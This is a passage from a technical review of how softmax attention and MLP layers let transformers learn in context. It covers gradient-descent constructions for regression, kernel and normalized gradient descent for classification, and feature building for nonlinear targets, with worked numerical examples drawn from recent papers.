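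The approximation fails for distant queries because the attention scores are no longer small. For a query of 30, linear attention returns the correct 60, but the pair with γ = 0.1 returns only 15.6. The pair's output can never exceed 16, which is 2μ times the largest label.

Centring also makes the pair differ from linear attention when the inputs do not average to zero. If the context shifts to x = 0, 1, 3, 4 and the rule stays y = 2x, the linear layer with η = 0.4 learns a weight of 5.2 and predicts 15.6 at the query 3. The pair with γ = 0.1 still predicts 5.66, because the shift multiplies all its exponentials by a common factor and adds the same constant to both averages. The pair would get a rule with an intercept wrong, though, because the subtraction removes any constant in the labels.

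He et al. use the same expansion to show that 2H softmax heads can approximate any layer of H linear heads if the tokens are centred. Softmax attention can therefore still approximate the one-step predictor, but with twice as many heads.

### Why one head is sharper than two

Training could have made a single head just as flat as the members of a pair, but it ended with a scale four times as large. An approximate formula for the training loss explains the difference. For one head, with σ² for the noise variance and d for the input dimension, it is

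loss ≈ σ² + (1 − μω)² + μ² · ((1 + σ²)/N) · exp(dω²)

The first term is noise in the query's own label, which no method can predict. The second is error in the slope. With Gaussian inputs, a head returns ω w·x_q on average and the output weight μ scales the result, so the slope is right only if μω = 1. The third is sampling error from averaging a finite number of labels. It grows with ω because a sharper head concentrates its weight on fewer examples, and with μ because the output weight multiplies the error in the average.

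A flat head needs a large μ to get the slope right, and this magnifies the error in its average label. A sharp head needs a smaller μ but averages fewer labels. For a given ω, the best μ leaves a loss of σ² + a/(1 + a), where

a = ((1 + σ²)/N) · exp(dω²)/ω²

The ratio exp(dω²)/ω² is smallest when dω² = 1, so the best scale is ω = 1/√d, or about 0.45 in five dimensions. The trained value of 0.52 is a little higher, but by the formula its loss is only about 0.01 above the minimum.

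With a second head of opposite sign, much of the sampling error cancels. When both heads are nearly flat, they average the same labels with nearly the same weights and make nearly the same error. In the formula, the errors of heads with scales ω and ω′ have a covariance proportional to exp(dωω′). For the pair this adds up to 2μ²(exp(dγ²) − exp(−dγ²)), or 4μ² sinh(dγ²), and the loss becomes

loss ≈ σ² + (1 − 2μγ)² + 4μ² · ((1 + σ²)/N) · sinh(dγ²)

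(The paper's main text omits the square on the size of μ in the last term, but the general formula requires it and the appendix includes it.) For a given γ, the minimum is again σ² + a/(1 + a), with a = ((1 + σ²)/N) · sinh(dγ²)/γ². As γ decreases to zero, a decreases to (1 + σ²)d/N. The best pair is therefore the limit in which γ goes to zero and μ goes to infinity, with the learning rate 2μγ approaching 1/(1 + (1 + σ²)d/N).

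With d = 5, N = 40 and σ² = 0.1, the formulas give a minimum loss of about 0.37 for one head and 0.22 for two. Both include 0.1 of unavoidable noise. He and colleagues do not report these losses. The values of a for one and two heads differ by a factor of e, so according to the formula one head needs about 2.7 times as many examples to match two heads.

These figures are approximate. An exact calculation for one plain gradient step gives a minimum loss of 0.24 instead of 0.22. He and colleagues prove that the formula's error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/5) when the scales are not too large, but this does not guarantee accuracy at 40 examples. The numerical evidence for the formula is stronger. Plots of the true loss for two heads agree well with it, especially at small ω or μ, and training on the approximate loss reproduces the course of real training.

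### How training reaches the pair

When training starts from small random values, ω and μ first take the same sign within each head. The gradient step for μ contains a multiple of ω and the step for ω contains a multiple of μ, so each moves towards the sign of the other. Another part of the gradient changes every head's μ by the same amount until the output weights sum to zero. This stage ends when the sum of μω over the heads reaches the best learning rate, which is 0.88 in this setting. Smaller terms in the loss then dominate and equalize the size of ω across all heads that are still active.

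He and colleagues traced the full training path of two heads on the approximate loss, from starting values of 0.001 and −0.001. Both ω and μ first grow exponentially at nearly the same rate. The scale ω then peaks at about 0.57 and declines towards zero, while μ keeps growing. The two heads thus pass close to the scale where a single head settles, then move on to flatter attention. In the full model, trained from random starting weights, ω rose and fell in the same way. But their argument for the final decline is heuristic, and their optimality theorem covers only the approximate loss and heads with equal scales.

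In practice, ω stopped at about 0.13 instead of zero. He et al. attribute this to a long, shallow valley in the loss, where the stopping point depends on the learning rate, batch size and number of steps. By the formula, the loss at 0.13 is about 0.0001 above its limit, so reducing ω further would barely lower the loss.

He and colleagues call the resulting predictor nearly Bayes-optimal "up to a proportional factor", but that factor can be large. They bound the ratio of the predictor's loss to the best possible loss when N and d grow together. At d/N = 1/8 and noise variance 0.1, the values used in the experiments, the bound is about 2.1. At noise variance 0.01 it is about 12. The two-head layer recovers only what one layer of linear attention can do, which is a single gradient step. That step leaves an error even when the labels are noiseless, whereas ridge regression leaves almost none,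 so the predictor does worse relative to ridge regression as the noise falls.

### Longer prompts and other activations

Softmax attention has an advantage over linear attention when the prompt length differs from training. He et al. trained models on prompts of 40 examples and tested them on prompts of 10 to 100. Beyond 40 examples, the error kept falling for softmax models, with one head or several, but started to rise for linear attention.

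Listing every example in the four-point context twice shows why. A linear head with the fixed factor 0.1 then sums eight products instead of four, so its prediction at the query 3 doubles from 6 to 12. The softmax pair's prediction stays the same, because each head's numerator and denominator both double. This advantage comes from the denominator, not the exponential. Linear attention that divides by the current number of examples has it too, and the linear layer of Zhang and colleagues improved with longer test prompts.

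Even the softmax pair keeps the learning rate it learned at the training length. The best rate for an infinitely long prompt is 1, but the trained weights give 2μγ ≈ 0.887. On such a prompt, the pair would predict 0.887 w·x_q and have an error of about 0.013 above the noise.

He and colleagues tested what the exponential contributes by replacing it in two-head models with 1 + Cx, (1 + Cx)² and 1 + tanh(x), for several values of C, while keeping the denominator. Near zero, each of these functions is close to a constant plus a multiple of x. Training again produced one positive and one negative head. The scales and output weights differed considerably between functions, but the implied learning rates were all between 0.88 and 1.01, and the prediction errors closely matched those of gradient descent, with slight deviations on short prompts for the squared function. So on this task, a trained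 pair of heads uses little of the exponential beyond its slope at zero.

### Correlated inputs and several outputs

When the inputs are correlated, linear attention learns preconditioned gradient descent, and the two-head softmax layer appears to do the same. He and colleagues gave inputs i and j a correlation of 0.5^|i−j|. The output weights kept their pattern, but the query-key matrices became γΩ and −γΩ, where Ω is no longer a multiple of the identity. By the same expansion, Ω is the preconditioning matrix. It closely resembles the inverse of

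(1 + 1/N) Σ + ((tr Σ + dσ²)/N) I

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and tr Σ is the sum of its diagonal entries. Apart from the noise term, this is the matrix that Ahn and colleagues derived for linear attention. The plain inverse of Σ fits less well. It has zeros two places off the diagonal, where both Ω and the adjusted inverse have small nonzero entries. He and colleagues offer the match as a conjecture.

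They also trained the layer to predict two labels at once from six inputs. The first label depended on inputs 1 to 4 and the second on inputs 3 to 6. With four heads, each label had its own pair of heads, which compared only the inputs relevant to that label. With two heads, a single pair served both labels and gave slightly more weight to the two shared inputs. With three heads, one acted as a negative head for the first label and a positive head for the second, and the three together still approximated two independent gradient steps. He and colleagues call this superposition, a term for packing several functions into too few components.

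### When a single head is enough

A pair of flat heads approximates a gradient step on any inputs that keep the scores small. With Gaussian inputs, a single head can do the same, but it needs a very long prompt, because its output is linear in the query only in the long-prompt limit described in the previous section. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2026) uses this limit to analyse training.

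If the tokens are Gaussian with mean m and covariance Γ, the output of a softmax head for a query token z tends, as the prompt grows, to

W_V (m + Γ W_Kᵀ W_Q z)

When m = 0, this is exactly the limit of linear attention divided by the prompt length. Regression prompts with centred Gaussian inputs qualify, because for a fixed w the label is a linear function of the input, so the two are jointly Gaussian. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) reports the same equivalence for values with no constant term.

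At finite length, Boursier and Boyer bound the average squared distance between a head's output and this limit by a multiple of

s⁶ ln(N) / N^(c/s²)

Here s ≥ 1 measures the spread of the tokens, and c depends on the dimension and the head's matrices. The bound holds for any centred tokens whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, but the limit is linear only for Gaussian tokens. A similar bound holds for the gradients under a further condition on moments. The exponent c/s² can be very small, so the bound does not establish what prompt length is enough in practice.

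Sharp heads converge especially slowly. In *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2025) prove a rate of C(R)/√N over all queries within distance R of zero, but C(R) grows exponentially with R. They obtain only a logarithmic rate as softmax approaches attending to the best match alone.

Boursier and Boyer also extend the equivalence to training. If gradient flow on infinitely long prompts keeps the weights bounded, then gradient flow on long enough finite prompts reaches a loss at most slightly higher than in the infinite case. Combined with the convergence theorem of Zhang and colleagues for linear attention, this shows that one softmax head learns noiseless linear regression to any desired accuracy, given long enough prompts. The theorem allows correlated Gaussian inputs with an invertible covariance matrix. It requires small initial weights in a special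 block pattern, and it doesn't give the prompt length needed or the speed of training.

Their experiments used the same five-dimensional task with noise variance 0.1, and trained and tested each model at the same prompt length. Linear attention, divided by the prompt length, had lower loss than one-head softmax attention at every length. The gap narrowed as prompts grew, and both losses approached the noise level. These results are compatible with those of He and colleagues, whose softmax models did better when the test length changed and the linear model could not adjust. They also fit the loss formula, in which a single softmax head needs more examples than a gradient step but matches it in the limit of many examples. Linear attention was less stable to train, and some of its runs failed and had to be restarted from another random seed.

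The infinite-prompt theory and the loss formula give different final scales for a single head because sampling error affects only finite prompts. With infinitely many examples, every ω with μω = 1 gives the same perfect predictions, so the starting weights determine which one training reaches. For uncorrelated inputs with variance one, gradient flow on infinite prompts ends at ω = d^(−1/4), or about 0.67 in five dimensions. On finite prompts, sampling error favours the formula's value of 1/√d, or 0.45. Boursier and Boyer's theorem guarantees a low loss at the end of training but does not fix the final weights at a given prompt length.

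### Why other heads remained smoothers

Most of the smoothing and lookup theorems in the previous section exclude the two-head solution because they study one head with μ fixed at 1. Such a head cannot subtract the average label or amplify a small difference. These theorems also use non-Gaussian inputs, and in the linear tasks of Huang and colleagues the prompt contained exact copies of the query's input, which favours a sharp head.

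Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, show that attention becomes selective again when the inputs form clusters. If the clusters are Gaussian with the same covariance, a softmax head's output on an infinite prompt is a linear function of the query plus a weighted average of the cluster means. The weights are a softmax that depends on the query, so the head gives more weight to the clusters that best match it. Linear attention weights each cluster by its share of the prompt, regardless of the query.

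A one-dimensional case makes the difference concrete. Let half the inputs cluster around −2 and half around 2, each with variance 0.25, and let the labels be y = 2x. On an endless prompt, a head with μ = 1 returns

2 · (0.25 ω x_q + 2 tanh(2ω x_q))

With ω = 1, doubling the query from 1 to 2 raises the prediction only from 4.36 to 5.00, because at 1 the head already puts most of its attention on the cluster around 2. With a very small ω, the tanh is nearly linear, so the output is again nearly proportional to the query. A pair of heads with flat attention could therefore still take a gradient step on these clustered inputs, while a single head with sharp attention would not, however long the prompt.

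## What does softmax attention compute in classification and other nonlinear tasks?

The gradient steps in the previous section fit a linear function, which works poorly when the labels follow a curve or are classes. Gradient descent can also update the function itself. *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context* (Cheng, Chen and Sra, 2023) shows that attention can do this, one step per layer, if the function that turns queries and keys into attention weights is a kernel. A kernel K(x, x′) is a similarity measure equal to the dot product of the features of x and the same features of x′. There can be infinitely many features, because the method only computes K.

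### Gradient descent on a function

Start from the function f = 0 and measure its fit by the sum of squared errors on the examples. One step of kernel gradient descent is then

f(x) ← f(x) + r Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i)) K(x, x_i)

where r is the step size. Each example adds a copy of the kernel centred on its own input, scaled by its residual, which is the part of its label that f does not yet fit. With K(x, x′) = x·x′ this is ordinary gradient descent on a linear function.

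The construction is the linear one of von Oswald and colleagues, with K replacing the dot product. Each example token's label slot again holds that example's residual, and the query token's label slot holds −f(x_q).

Cheng and colleagues also show when this method is optimal. Suppose the labels come from a Gaussian process with kernel K, meaning that they are jointly Gaussian and the covariance of y_i and y_j is K(x_i, x_j). The prediction with the lowest average error is then vᵀM⁻¹y, where M holds the similarities between examples, v those between the query and the examples, and y the labels. Gradient descent with small steps converges to this prediction, so the construction approaches Bayes-optimal predictions as the number of layers grows, if the attention kernel matches K. If K is a sum of several kernels, one attention head per kernel is enough.

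### What the softmax denominator changes

Softmax attention uses the exponential kernel exp(x·x′/σ²) but divides by a sum. With the same weights as in the construction, each layer performs

f(x) ← f(x) + r τ(x) Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i)) exp(x·x_i/σ²), where τ(x) = 1 / Σ_j exp(x·x_j/σ²)

The factor τ differs from token to token, so softmax attention is not a kernel and the optimality theorem does not cover it.

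The table shows roughly how much this matters for the three points on the unit circle from the section on kernel smoothers, which are at 0°, 60° and 180° and have labels 1, 3 and 10. The values come from the softmax update with σ = 1 and r = 1.

| Layers | Prediction at 0° (label 1) | Prediction at 20° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 1.91 |
| many | 1.00 | 1.47 |

One layer of softmax attention is a plain kernel smoother, which doesn't exactly fit even the labels in its context. Later layers correct these errors. After many layers, exponential attention without the denominator would output 1.45 for the query at 20°, so in this example the two versions give nearly the same result.

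The softmax denominator helped shallow networks in experiments by Cheng and colleagues. They trained transformers on labels from Gaussian processes with linear, ReLU and exponential similarity functions, and tested four kinds of attention on each. Excluding softmax, the attention function that matched the similarity function behind the labels gave the lowest error. On exponential labels, three layers of softmax attention beat three layers of exponential attention when the prompt had at least six examples. With 14 examples, the gap became very small at six layers. With six examples, exponential attention was ahead from five layers on.

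Cheng and colleagues conjecture that softmax attention makes more progress per step but uses the examples less effectively. It probably progresses faster because softmax weights sum to 1, so a step size of 1 is safe for any prompt, whereas exponential attention needs a step small enough for the most crowded prompt.

Cheng and colleagues prove, for softmax as well, that weights of this form are a stationary point of the training loss if certain blocks of the matrices are zero. The gradient vanishes at such a point, but training could still end somewhere else. In three-layer networks trained on 30 examples per prompt, most query-key matrices approached the predicted form, a multiple of the identity after a correction for the inputs' covariance. A few stalled at a relative distance of about 0.2 from it, and Cheng and colleagues could not say whether the optimizer had got stuck or had reached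 a different solution. When the layers could also change the inputs, they usually did, so the trained networks alternated kernel steps with rescalings of the inputs, much like the GD++ algorithm in deep linear networks.

### From cross-entropy loss to attention

Language models perform classification when they choose the next token from a vocabulary. Their training minimizes cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In *Softmax ≥ Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) worked out what one attention head can do with this loss.

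With C classes, let the label y_i be a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A linear classifier with weights W gives the classes the scores Wᵀx and turns these into probabilities p with a softmax at the output, separate from the one inside attention. The gradient of the loss on one example is x_i(p_i − y_i)ᵀ. At W = 0 every class has probability 1/C, so one step with learning rate η gives the query the class scores

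(η/N) Σ_i (y_i − 1/C) (x_i·x_q)

The 1/C term shifts every class score by the same amount, which doesn't change the output of the softmax. The scores are therefore equivalent to (η/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_q), the same formula as one step of gradient descent in regression, and a linear attention head computes them exactly. For kernel gradient descent, K(x_i, x_q) replaces the dot product.

Now take a softmax head and inputs of length one. Its attention weights are those of a Gaussian kernel K with bandwidth σ, and with an output weight c the class scores are

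c Σ_i y_i K(x_i, x_q) / Σ_j K(x_j, x_q)

This equals a kernel gradient step from zero with the learning rate

η = cN / Σ_j K(x_j, x_q)

Dragutinović and colleagues call this a context-adaptive learning rate. It is small when many examples lie near the query and large when few do. The name is somewhat loose, because gradient descent normally takes a step of one size and then evaluates the updated function at any point, while here the step size depends on the query.

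The softmax denominator makes the head respond to the proportion of nearby examples in each class instead of their number. For example, with five classes, a kernel step with a fixed learning rate might add 0.3 to a class's score for each nearby example of that class. If the query has 30 neighbours, all from one class, that class gets a probability above 99.9%. With only five neighbours, all from one class, it gets 53%. A softmax head gives the same answer in both cases because that class receives all of the attention.

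### Comparing trained heads with the formula

Each context in the test task has five new class vectors, drawn at random from the unit sphere and never shown to the model. The context has 100 points, 20 from each class, and every point belongs to the class with the nearest vector. The query comes from the same distribution as these points. The model is a single attention head without an MLP layer or normalization.

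A linear classifier could get every label right, since on the sphere the nearest class vector is also the one with the largest dot product. But one gradient step from zero uses the average of each class's examples in place of its class vector, which puts the boundaries in the wrong places. In two dimensions, trained linear attention had trouble with classes confined to small, dense arcs, while softmax attention handled them much better.

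Dragutinović and colleagues chose the constants in each formula by grid search, then compared the formula with the corresponding trained head. They used the three alignment measures of von Oswald and colleagues, which compare predictions and their derivatives with respect to the query, averaged over 100 contexts. They also compared loss, entropy and the probability of the correct class on 512 individual contexts. In five dimensions, the softmax head and its formula agreed closely on all of these measures. Linear attention matched an ordinary gradient step equally well.

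The trained matrices also had the predicted form, so Dragutinović and colleagues could read the two constants from the weights. In three dimensions, the output weight was 7.15 and the bandwidth was about 0.30. The formula reproduced the head's predictions with these values, but was much less accurate with moderately different ones. The head learned a narrower window in two dimensions and a wider one in higher dimensions, where few examples lie close to the query.

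The agreement was weaker in ten dimensions. The output weight was still growing at the end of training, although the loss curve looked flat, and the grid search found a best value near 8,000. An output weight that large suggests nearly flat attention, as in the regression pair of the previous section. That pair needed a second head to subtract the average label. In this task the classes are equally common, so the average label adds the same amount to every class score and the output softmax removes it. A single flat head can therefore approximate a linear gradient step.

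### Kernel width against step size

The softmax head has two advantages over the linear one: a kernel width that training can adjust and a step size that varies with the query. Dragutinović and colleagues separated their effects by comparing four models in two dimensions.

| Model | Kernel width suited to the task | Adaptive step size |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | no | no |
| Softmax attention with σ fixed at 1 | no | yes |
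| Kernel gradient step, constants from grid search | yes | no |
| Softmax attention, fully trained | yes | yes |

The adaptive step size helped little when the kernel width was fixed at 1. The kernel step with a well-chosen width and a constant learning rate was about as accurate as the full softmax head, but its loss was higher because its probabilities were less confident. A larger learning rate would have raised the confidence of its wrong predictions too. So the kernel width accounts for most of the accuracy, and the denominator mainly improves the probabilities.

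A second experiment shows why no constant learning rate works well everywhere. Each class contributes 20 points regardless of its region's size, so class vectors that lie close together produce a crowded stretch of the circle. Dragutinović and colleagues selected 3,996 contexts with uneven crowding and placed the query once in the densest spot and once in the sparsest. The best learning rate differed between the two, so a constant rate had to be a compromise. The adaptive rate changed with the best rate. It was lower in the dense spots, where several classes usually meet and smaller steps are safer, and higher in the sparse ones, where a single class tends to dominate.

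### Selecting and eliminating

Across 20 random seeds per setting, the head usually learned selection, attending to the examples most similar to the query and raising the scores of their classes. In some runs it instead learned elimination, attending to the examples farthest from the query and lowering the scores of their classes. Elimination was more common when there were few classes. Ruling out one class identifies the correct one when there are only two, but leaves most classes possible when there are many.

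In the formula, elimination corresponds to a negative score scale and a negative output weight, like the negative head in the regression pair. When attention is flat, both strategies approximate the same linear gradient step. When attention is sharp, they differ, and elimination is not kernel gradient descent because its similarity function, −exp(−x·x′/σ²), is negative even between an input and itself, which is impossible for a kernel. Dragutinović and colleagues leave open what determines which strategy the model uses.

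### Normalized gradient descent

In Zhang and Cao's *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, the head compares the examples with a weight vector θ, rather than comparing inputs with each other as in the earlier constructions. The task has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and the network has to output a θ that separates them. Each example token holds the product z_i = y_i x_i, and the last token holds the current θ in place of the query input. θ classifies an example correctly when θ·z_i is positive.

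They measure the fit by the exponential loss, L(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i exp(−θ·z_i). Its gradient is −(1/N) Σ_i exp(−θ·z_i) z_i, and dividing the gradient by the loss gives

∇L(θ)/L(θ) = − Σ_i z_i exp(−θ·z_i) / Σ_j exp(−θ·z_j)

The right-hand side is a softmax average, up to sign. A head with scores −θ·z_i and values z_i therefore computes this average exactly, and the layer performs the update θ ← θ − α∇L(θ)/L(θ). The softmax denominator, which complicated the regression theory, equals N times the loss here. No small-score approximation is necessary, and one head per layer is enough.

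Optimization theorists call this normalized gradient descent, although the textbook version divides by the gradient's length instead of the loss. According to Zhang and Cao, adding an RMSNorm-style normalization to the construction gives the textbook version. The head's output already points along the negative gradient, so scaling it to a fixed length removes the loss from the formula.

As the layer is repeated, the direction of θ approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, the one whose boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest example. Suppose the context consists of z₁ = (2, 0) and z₂ = (0, 1), with α = 1 and θ initially 0. The first layer weights both examples equally and gives θ = (1, 0.5). The second example is now closer to the boundary, so the second layer gives it 82% of the attention and moves θ to about (1.36, 1.32). In later layers the attention weights settle near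 0.2 and 0.8, and each layer adds about (0.4, 0.8), which is the maximum-margin direction.

In general, by a known theorem on normalized gradient descent, the distance from the maximum-margin direction after L layers is at most of order log N/(αL). Plain gradient descent converges much more slowly, at a rate of log log L/log L. Its steps become tiny because the gradient shrinks with the loss as the fit improves, while normalized steps keep their size.

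### Training under a different teacher

Zhang and Cao then trained a single layer to imitate one plain gradient step on this loss. The inputs were Gaussian with variance s² in each direction, the starting θ was a random unit vector, and all weights began at zero. They prove that only two numbers become nonzero, the scale of the scores and the scale of the values, and that both converge when the prompt has at least on the order of d² examples. The score scale ends close to 1 and the value scale close to α exp(s²/2), where α is now the learning rate of the step being imitated. So the trained layer takes a normalized gradient step on slightly rescaled data.

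Zhang and Cao take this as evidence that transformers can discover algorithms distinct from the one used to supervise them, but the value scale suggests a more modest reading. For a random θ in high dimensions, the loss is typically about exp(s²/2), so the layer divides by the actual loss and multiplies by the typical one. On the training distribution, the layer's step is very close to the teacher's, and the training loss in the experiments fell nearly to zero. The two algorithms differ substantially only when the layer is applied repeatedly and the loss drops far below its typical value.

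Zhang and Cao looped the trained layer on 500 examples in 20 or 30 dimensions, using Gaussian, Laplace and uniform inputs with random covariances. Its successive outputs stayed close to the iterates of normalized gradient descent and beat plain gradient descent throughout. They also trained looped models of 5, 10 and 20 layers from scratch, with the true weight vector as the target. The 20-layer model developed the same block pattern in its weights, so the result depends less on the layer-by-layer training procedure. Their convergence proof does not cover this case.

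The final weights are finite, so the attention stays spread over many examples. In the threshold classification task of Le and colleagues, the scores instead grow without bound until the head picks out a single example. That head's error in locating the threshold equals the probability that it misclassifies a uniformly drawn query, so sharpening the attention further keeps reducing misclassification.

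### Is it a gradient step or an average?

Up to a constant factor, a kernel smoother (Nadaraya–Watson regression) is one kernel gradient step from zero divided by Σ_j K(x_j, x_q). The softmax head in the classification task also divides by this sum, so the close match that Dragutinović and colleagues found is equally a match with a kernel smoother on the class labels, and no measurement of the head's predictions could distinguish the two descriptions. Their ablation is slight evidence for the smoother, because including the denominator, which a standard gradient step lacks, improved the loss.

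One step is also not enough to identify the loss function, because squared error and cross-entropy give the same sum when the starting point is zero. They differ at the second step, where squared error uses the residuals y_i − f(x_i) and cross-entropy uses y_i − p_i, with p_i the current class probabilities for example i. These probabilities are a nonlinear function of the scores, so a stack of identical heads that only adds up residuals cannot take the second cross-entropy step. Wang, Convertino and colleagues (2025), in *On Understanding Attention-Based In-Context Learning for Categorical Data*, designed a network that can take many such steps exactly, with a self-attention layer followed by a cross-attention layer in each block.

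Better evidence would have to come from multilayer networks. If a trained network runs kernel gradient descent, the label slots of its example tokens should hold residuals after the first layer, and an example the first layer already fits should no longer influence the second. When a query coincides with an example, its prediction should move closer to that example's label with each layer, as in the table for the circle, even if the attention stays wide. If the network only smoothed the labels again, the prediction would move further from that label.

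Cheng and colleagues' experiments only partly support the gradient interpretation. The query-key matrices they measured would look the same in a smoother, since both methods use a multiple of the identity to compare inputs. The improvement from adding layers is harder to explain with a smoother, and it is consistent with the theory, in which the error approaches the Bayes-optimal level.

Moving examples far from the query would be a sharper test of the looped classifier. A narrow smoother's prediction would barely change. A maximum-margin classifier's prediction can change at any distance if the moved example was among those nearest the boundary, but it stays the same if the example was well inside its class and remains there. Zhang and Cao's comparison with the iterates of normalized gradient descent already distinguishes their model from a smoother over inputs, because the network explicitly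 contains the weight vector θ, which follows the predicted path from layer to layer.

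## How do MLP layers let the model learn nonlinear functions in context?

Transformers can also learn nonlinear functions from a prompt. Garg and colleagues trained standard transformers to learn two-layer neural networks and decision trees in context, and the transformers matched or beat algorithms designed for each task. Softmax attention can supply some of the nonlinearity through its kernel, but many theories attribute it to the MLP layers. The MLP turns each input into features, such as squares and products of its entries, and attention fits a linear function of these features to the labels. The network's weights determine how the features are computed, which is the same for every prompt, while the coefficients of the linear function depend on the examples.

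### A parabola from four points

On the four-point context x = −2, −1, 1, 2 with labels y = x², linear attention predicts zero for every query. Adding a constant 1 to each token lets it predict the average label, 2.5, but it still predicts the same value for every query.

Now suppose an MLP layer replaces x with the features 1, x and x² − 2.5. The mean of x² in this context is 2.5, so subtracting it makes the third feature orthogonal to the constant feature.

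| x_i | y_i | y_i · 1 | y_i x_i | y_i (x_i² − 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 4 | −8 | 6 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.25 |

The mean squares of the three features are 1, 2.5 and 2.25. Dividing the averages in the last three columns by these numbers gives the coefficients 2.5, 0 and 1. The prediction is therefore 2.5 + (x_q² − 2.5) = x_q², which is correct for every query. This calculation is one preconditioned gradient step. If the next prompt has the same inputs and the rule y = 3x² + x, the same weights recover that rule too.

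### Why more linear attention does not help

Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan (2025) prove in *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* that a stack of linear attention layers cannot produce squares of the query, no matter how many layers it has. This is true even though each layer multiplies three copies of its input together, so that L layers compute a polynomial of degree up to 3^L in the entries of the prompt.

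Their proof follows the query through the layers. Attention sums over the examples only, so the example tokens never depend on the query. In the first layer, each score is a dot product between an example and the query token, and the values come from the examples. The layer therefore adds something linear in the query to the query token. The token remains linear in the query, so the same argument applies to the next layer. The final prediction has the form b·x_q plus a constant, where b and the constant can be complicated functions of the examples. All the high powers are in the examples. (The argument needs the mask that stops the query token from attending to itself, since otherwise the layer could multiply the query by itself.)

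So for any target function, the expected error is at least that of the best linear predictor. Sun and colleagues use random quadratic functions of d Gaussian variables, in which the constant and the coefficient of each linear, square and product term are standard normal. For four variables, the mean squared label is 23, and a linear predictor has an error of at least 14.

In *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) calculate how the nonlinear part of a target function affects one linear attention layer, which cannot fit it. Their targets are single-index functions, y = f(w·x), which depend on the input only through one projection. They expand f in Hermite polynomials, a series beginning 1, z, z² − 1 whose terms are uncorrelated for a standard Gaussian z. In high dimensions, the layer learns the linear term, and the other terms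 act as label noise. For f(z) = sin z, the linear term accounts for about 85% of the mean squared label. The remaining 15%, about 0.06, is an error floor that neither more training prompts nor more varied tasks can lower. The function f(z) = z² − 1 has no linear term, so the error does not depend on the length of the prompt.

### Features from products

Sun and colleagues supply the missing features with a bilinear feed-forward layer,

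h ← h + (W₀h) ⊙ (W₁h)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. This is the simplest gated linear unit, a type of feed-forward layer that many current language models use in place of the plain two-layer MLP. The common variants also pass one of the two factors through a nonlinear function.

In the construction, each token holds a constant 1, the input x, some empty slots and the label. To fill a slot with x_j² − 1, one row of W₀ computes x_j − 1, the matching row of W₁ computes x_j + 1, and the layer multiplies the two. Other pairs of rows select x_j and x_k to produce x_j x_k. The layer does not change the label. Every quadratic function of x is now linear in the token's entries, and a linear attention layer takes one preconditioned gradient step on those entries, as in the parabola example. This amounts to kernel gradient descent with a polynomial kernel, except that the feed-forward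 layer computes the features explicitly.

This block's error falls as 1/n, where n is the number of examples. Sun and colleagues give the error as ((d+2)(d+1) + d)/(2n), or 17/n for four variables. The rate is right, but the constant is too small because the proof uses the square of the mean feature–label product where it should use the variance. The correct value for four variables is 874/n, or about 4.4 with 200 examples. That is well below the linear floor of 14, but one gradient step on this many features needs thousands of examples to be accurate.

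A single block also needs tokens large enough to hold all the quadratic features at once. Quadratic functions of d variables have (d+2)(d+1)/2 features, counting the constant and linear ones. In the general version of the result, the target is a random combination of m uncorrelated features with mean square one. If the layer's output captures only m′ of them, the error is at least m − m′ for any prompt length. The bound holds for every kind of feed-forward layer followed by linear attention, because the impossibility proof applies to the features as well as to raw inputs.

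With enough capacity and long enough prompts, the best feed-forward layer computes all the quadratic features, up to an invertible linear change of coordinates. The best attention weights for the features in the construction then approach the inverse of their covariance matrix. Sun and colleagues derive this by optimizing the feed-forward layer first and the attention layer second. They assume that each stage reaches its minimum, so the result does not show that gradient descent would find this solution.

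### Spreading the features over depth

A deep network can avoid the width limit by computing a few features at a time. Apart from the label, the construction needs only 2d + 1 slots, which hold the constant, the d inputs and d temporary features. For four variables, that is 9 slots instead of 15. In the first block, the feed-forward layer writes x₁x₁, …, x₁x_d into the temporary slots, and attention takes a gradient step on the coefficients of the features now present. As in the linear construction, it subtracts what it has fitted from the labels. The next feed-forward layer adds (x₂ − x₁)x to the temporary slots, which turns x₁x into x₂x, and attention then fits these features to what remains of the labels. After d blocks, attention has taken a gradient step on every quadratic feature, and the cycle can start again.

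This is block-coordinate descent, a form of gradient descent that updates one group of coefficients at a time. Later layers can also multiply existing features by another variable to form cubic and higher terms. The network needs more depth because its tokens are narrow. For cubic functions of four variables, one cycle through all the features takes up to 30 blocks.

Sun and colleagues trained such networks on prompts of 200 examples, with all feed-forward and attention weights free. Each token had 12 slots besides the label, enough for the 10 quadratic features of three variables but not for the 15 of four. The study compared a six-layer linear attention network with alternating networks of 4, 8 and 12 layers (2, 4 and 6 blocks). The linear network did much worse than the others, whose loss fell substantially with depth. The deeper networks also learned the four-variable task, which one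 block of this width could not. Depth helped with three variables too, even though one block has room for all those features, so the extra blocks probably provide further gradient steps as well. The eight-layer network's loss on the three-variable task varied by only about 0.00001 between runs.

The learned rule depended on the length of the training prompts. Sun and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on prompts of different lengths, starting at 100 examples. Training on longer prompts gave lower loss on long test prompts, but performance dropped quickly when the test prompt was shorter than those in training.

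A last experiment tested whether the network builds new features from earlier ones. The targets were ten-term cubic functions of four variables. Every feed-forward layer in one ten-layer network could use features from previous layers, while those in the other could use only the original inputs, which rules out cubic features. The first network did much better, though the second still improved with more examples, presumably by fitting the quadratic part. This confirms that composing features across layers matters for cubic tasks. It is weaker evidence for block-coordinate descent, because other algorithms that use cubic features would produce the same result and the restricted network also has fewer free weights.

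### Can training find the features?

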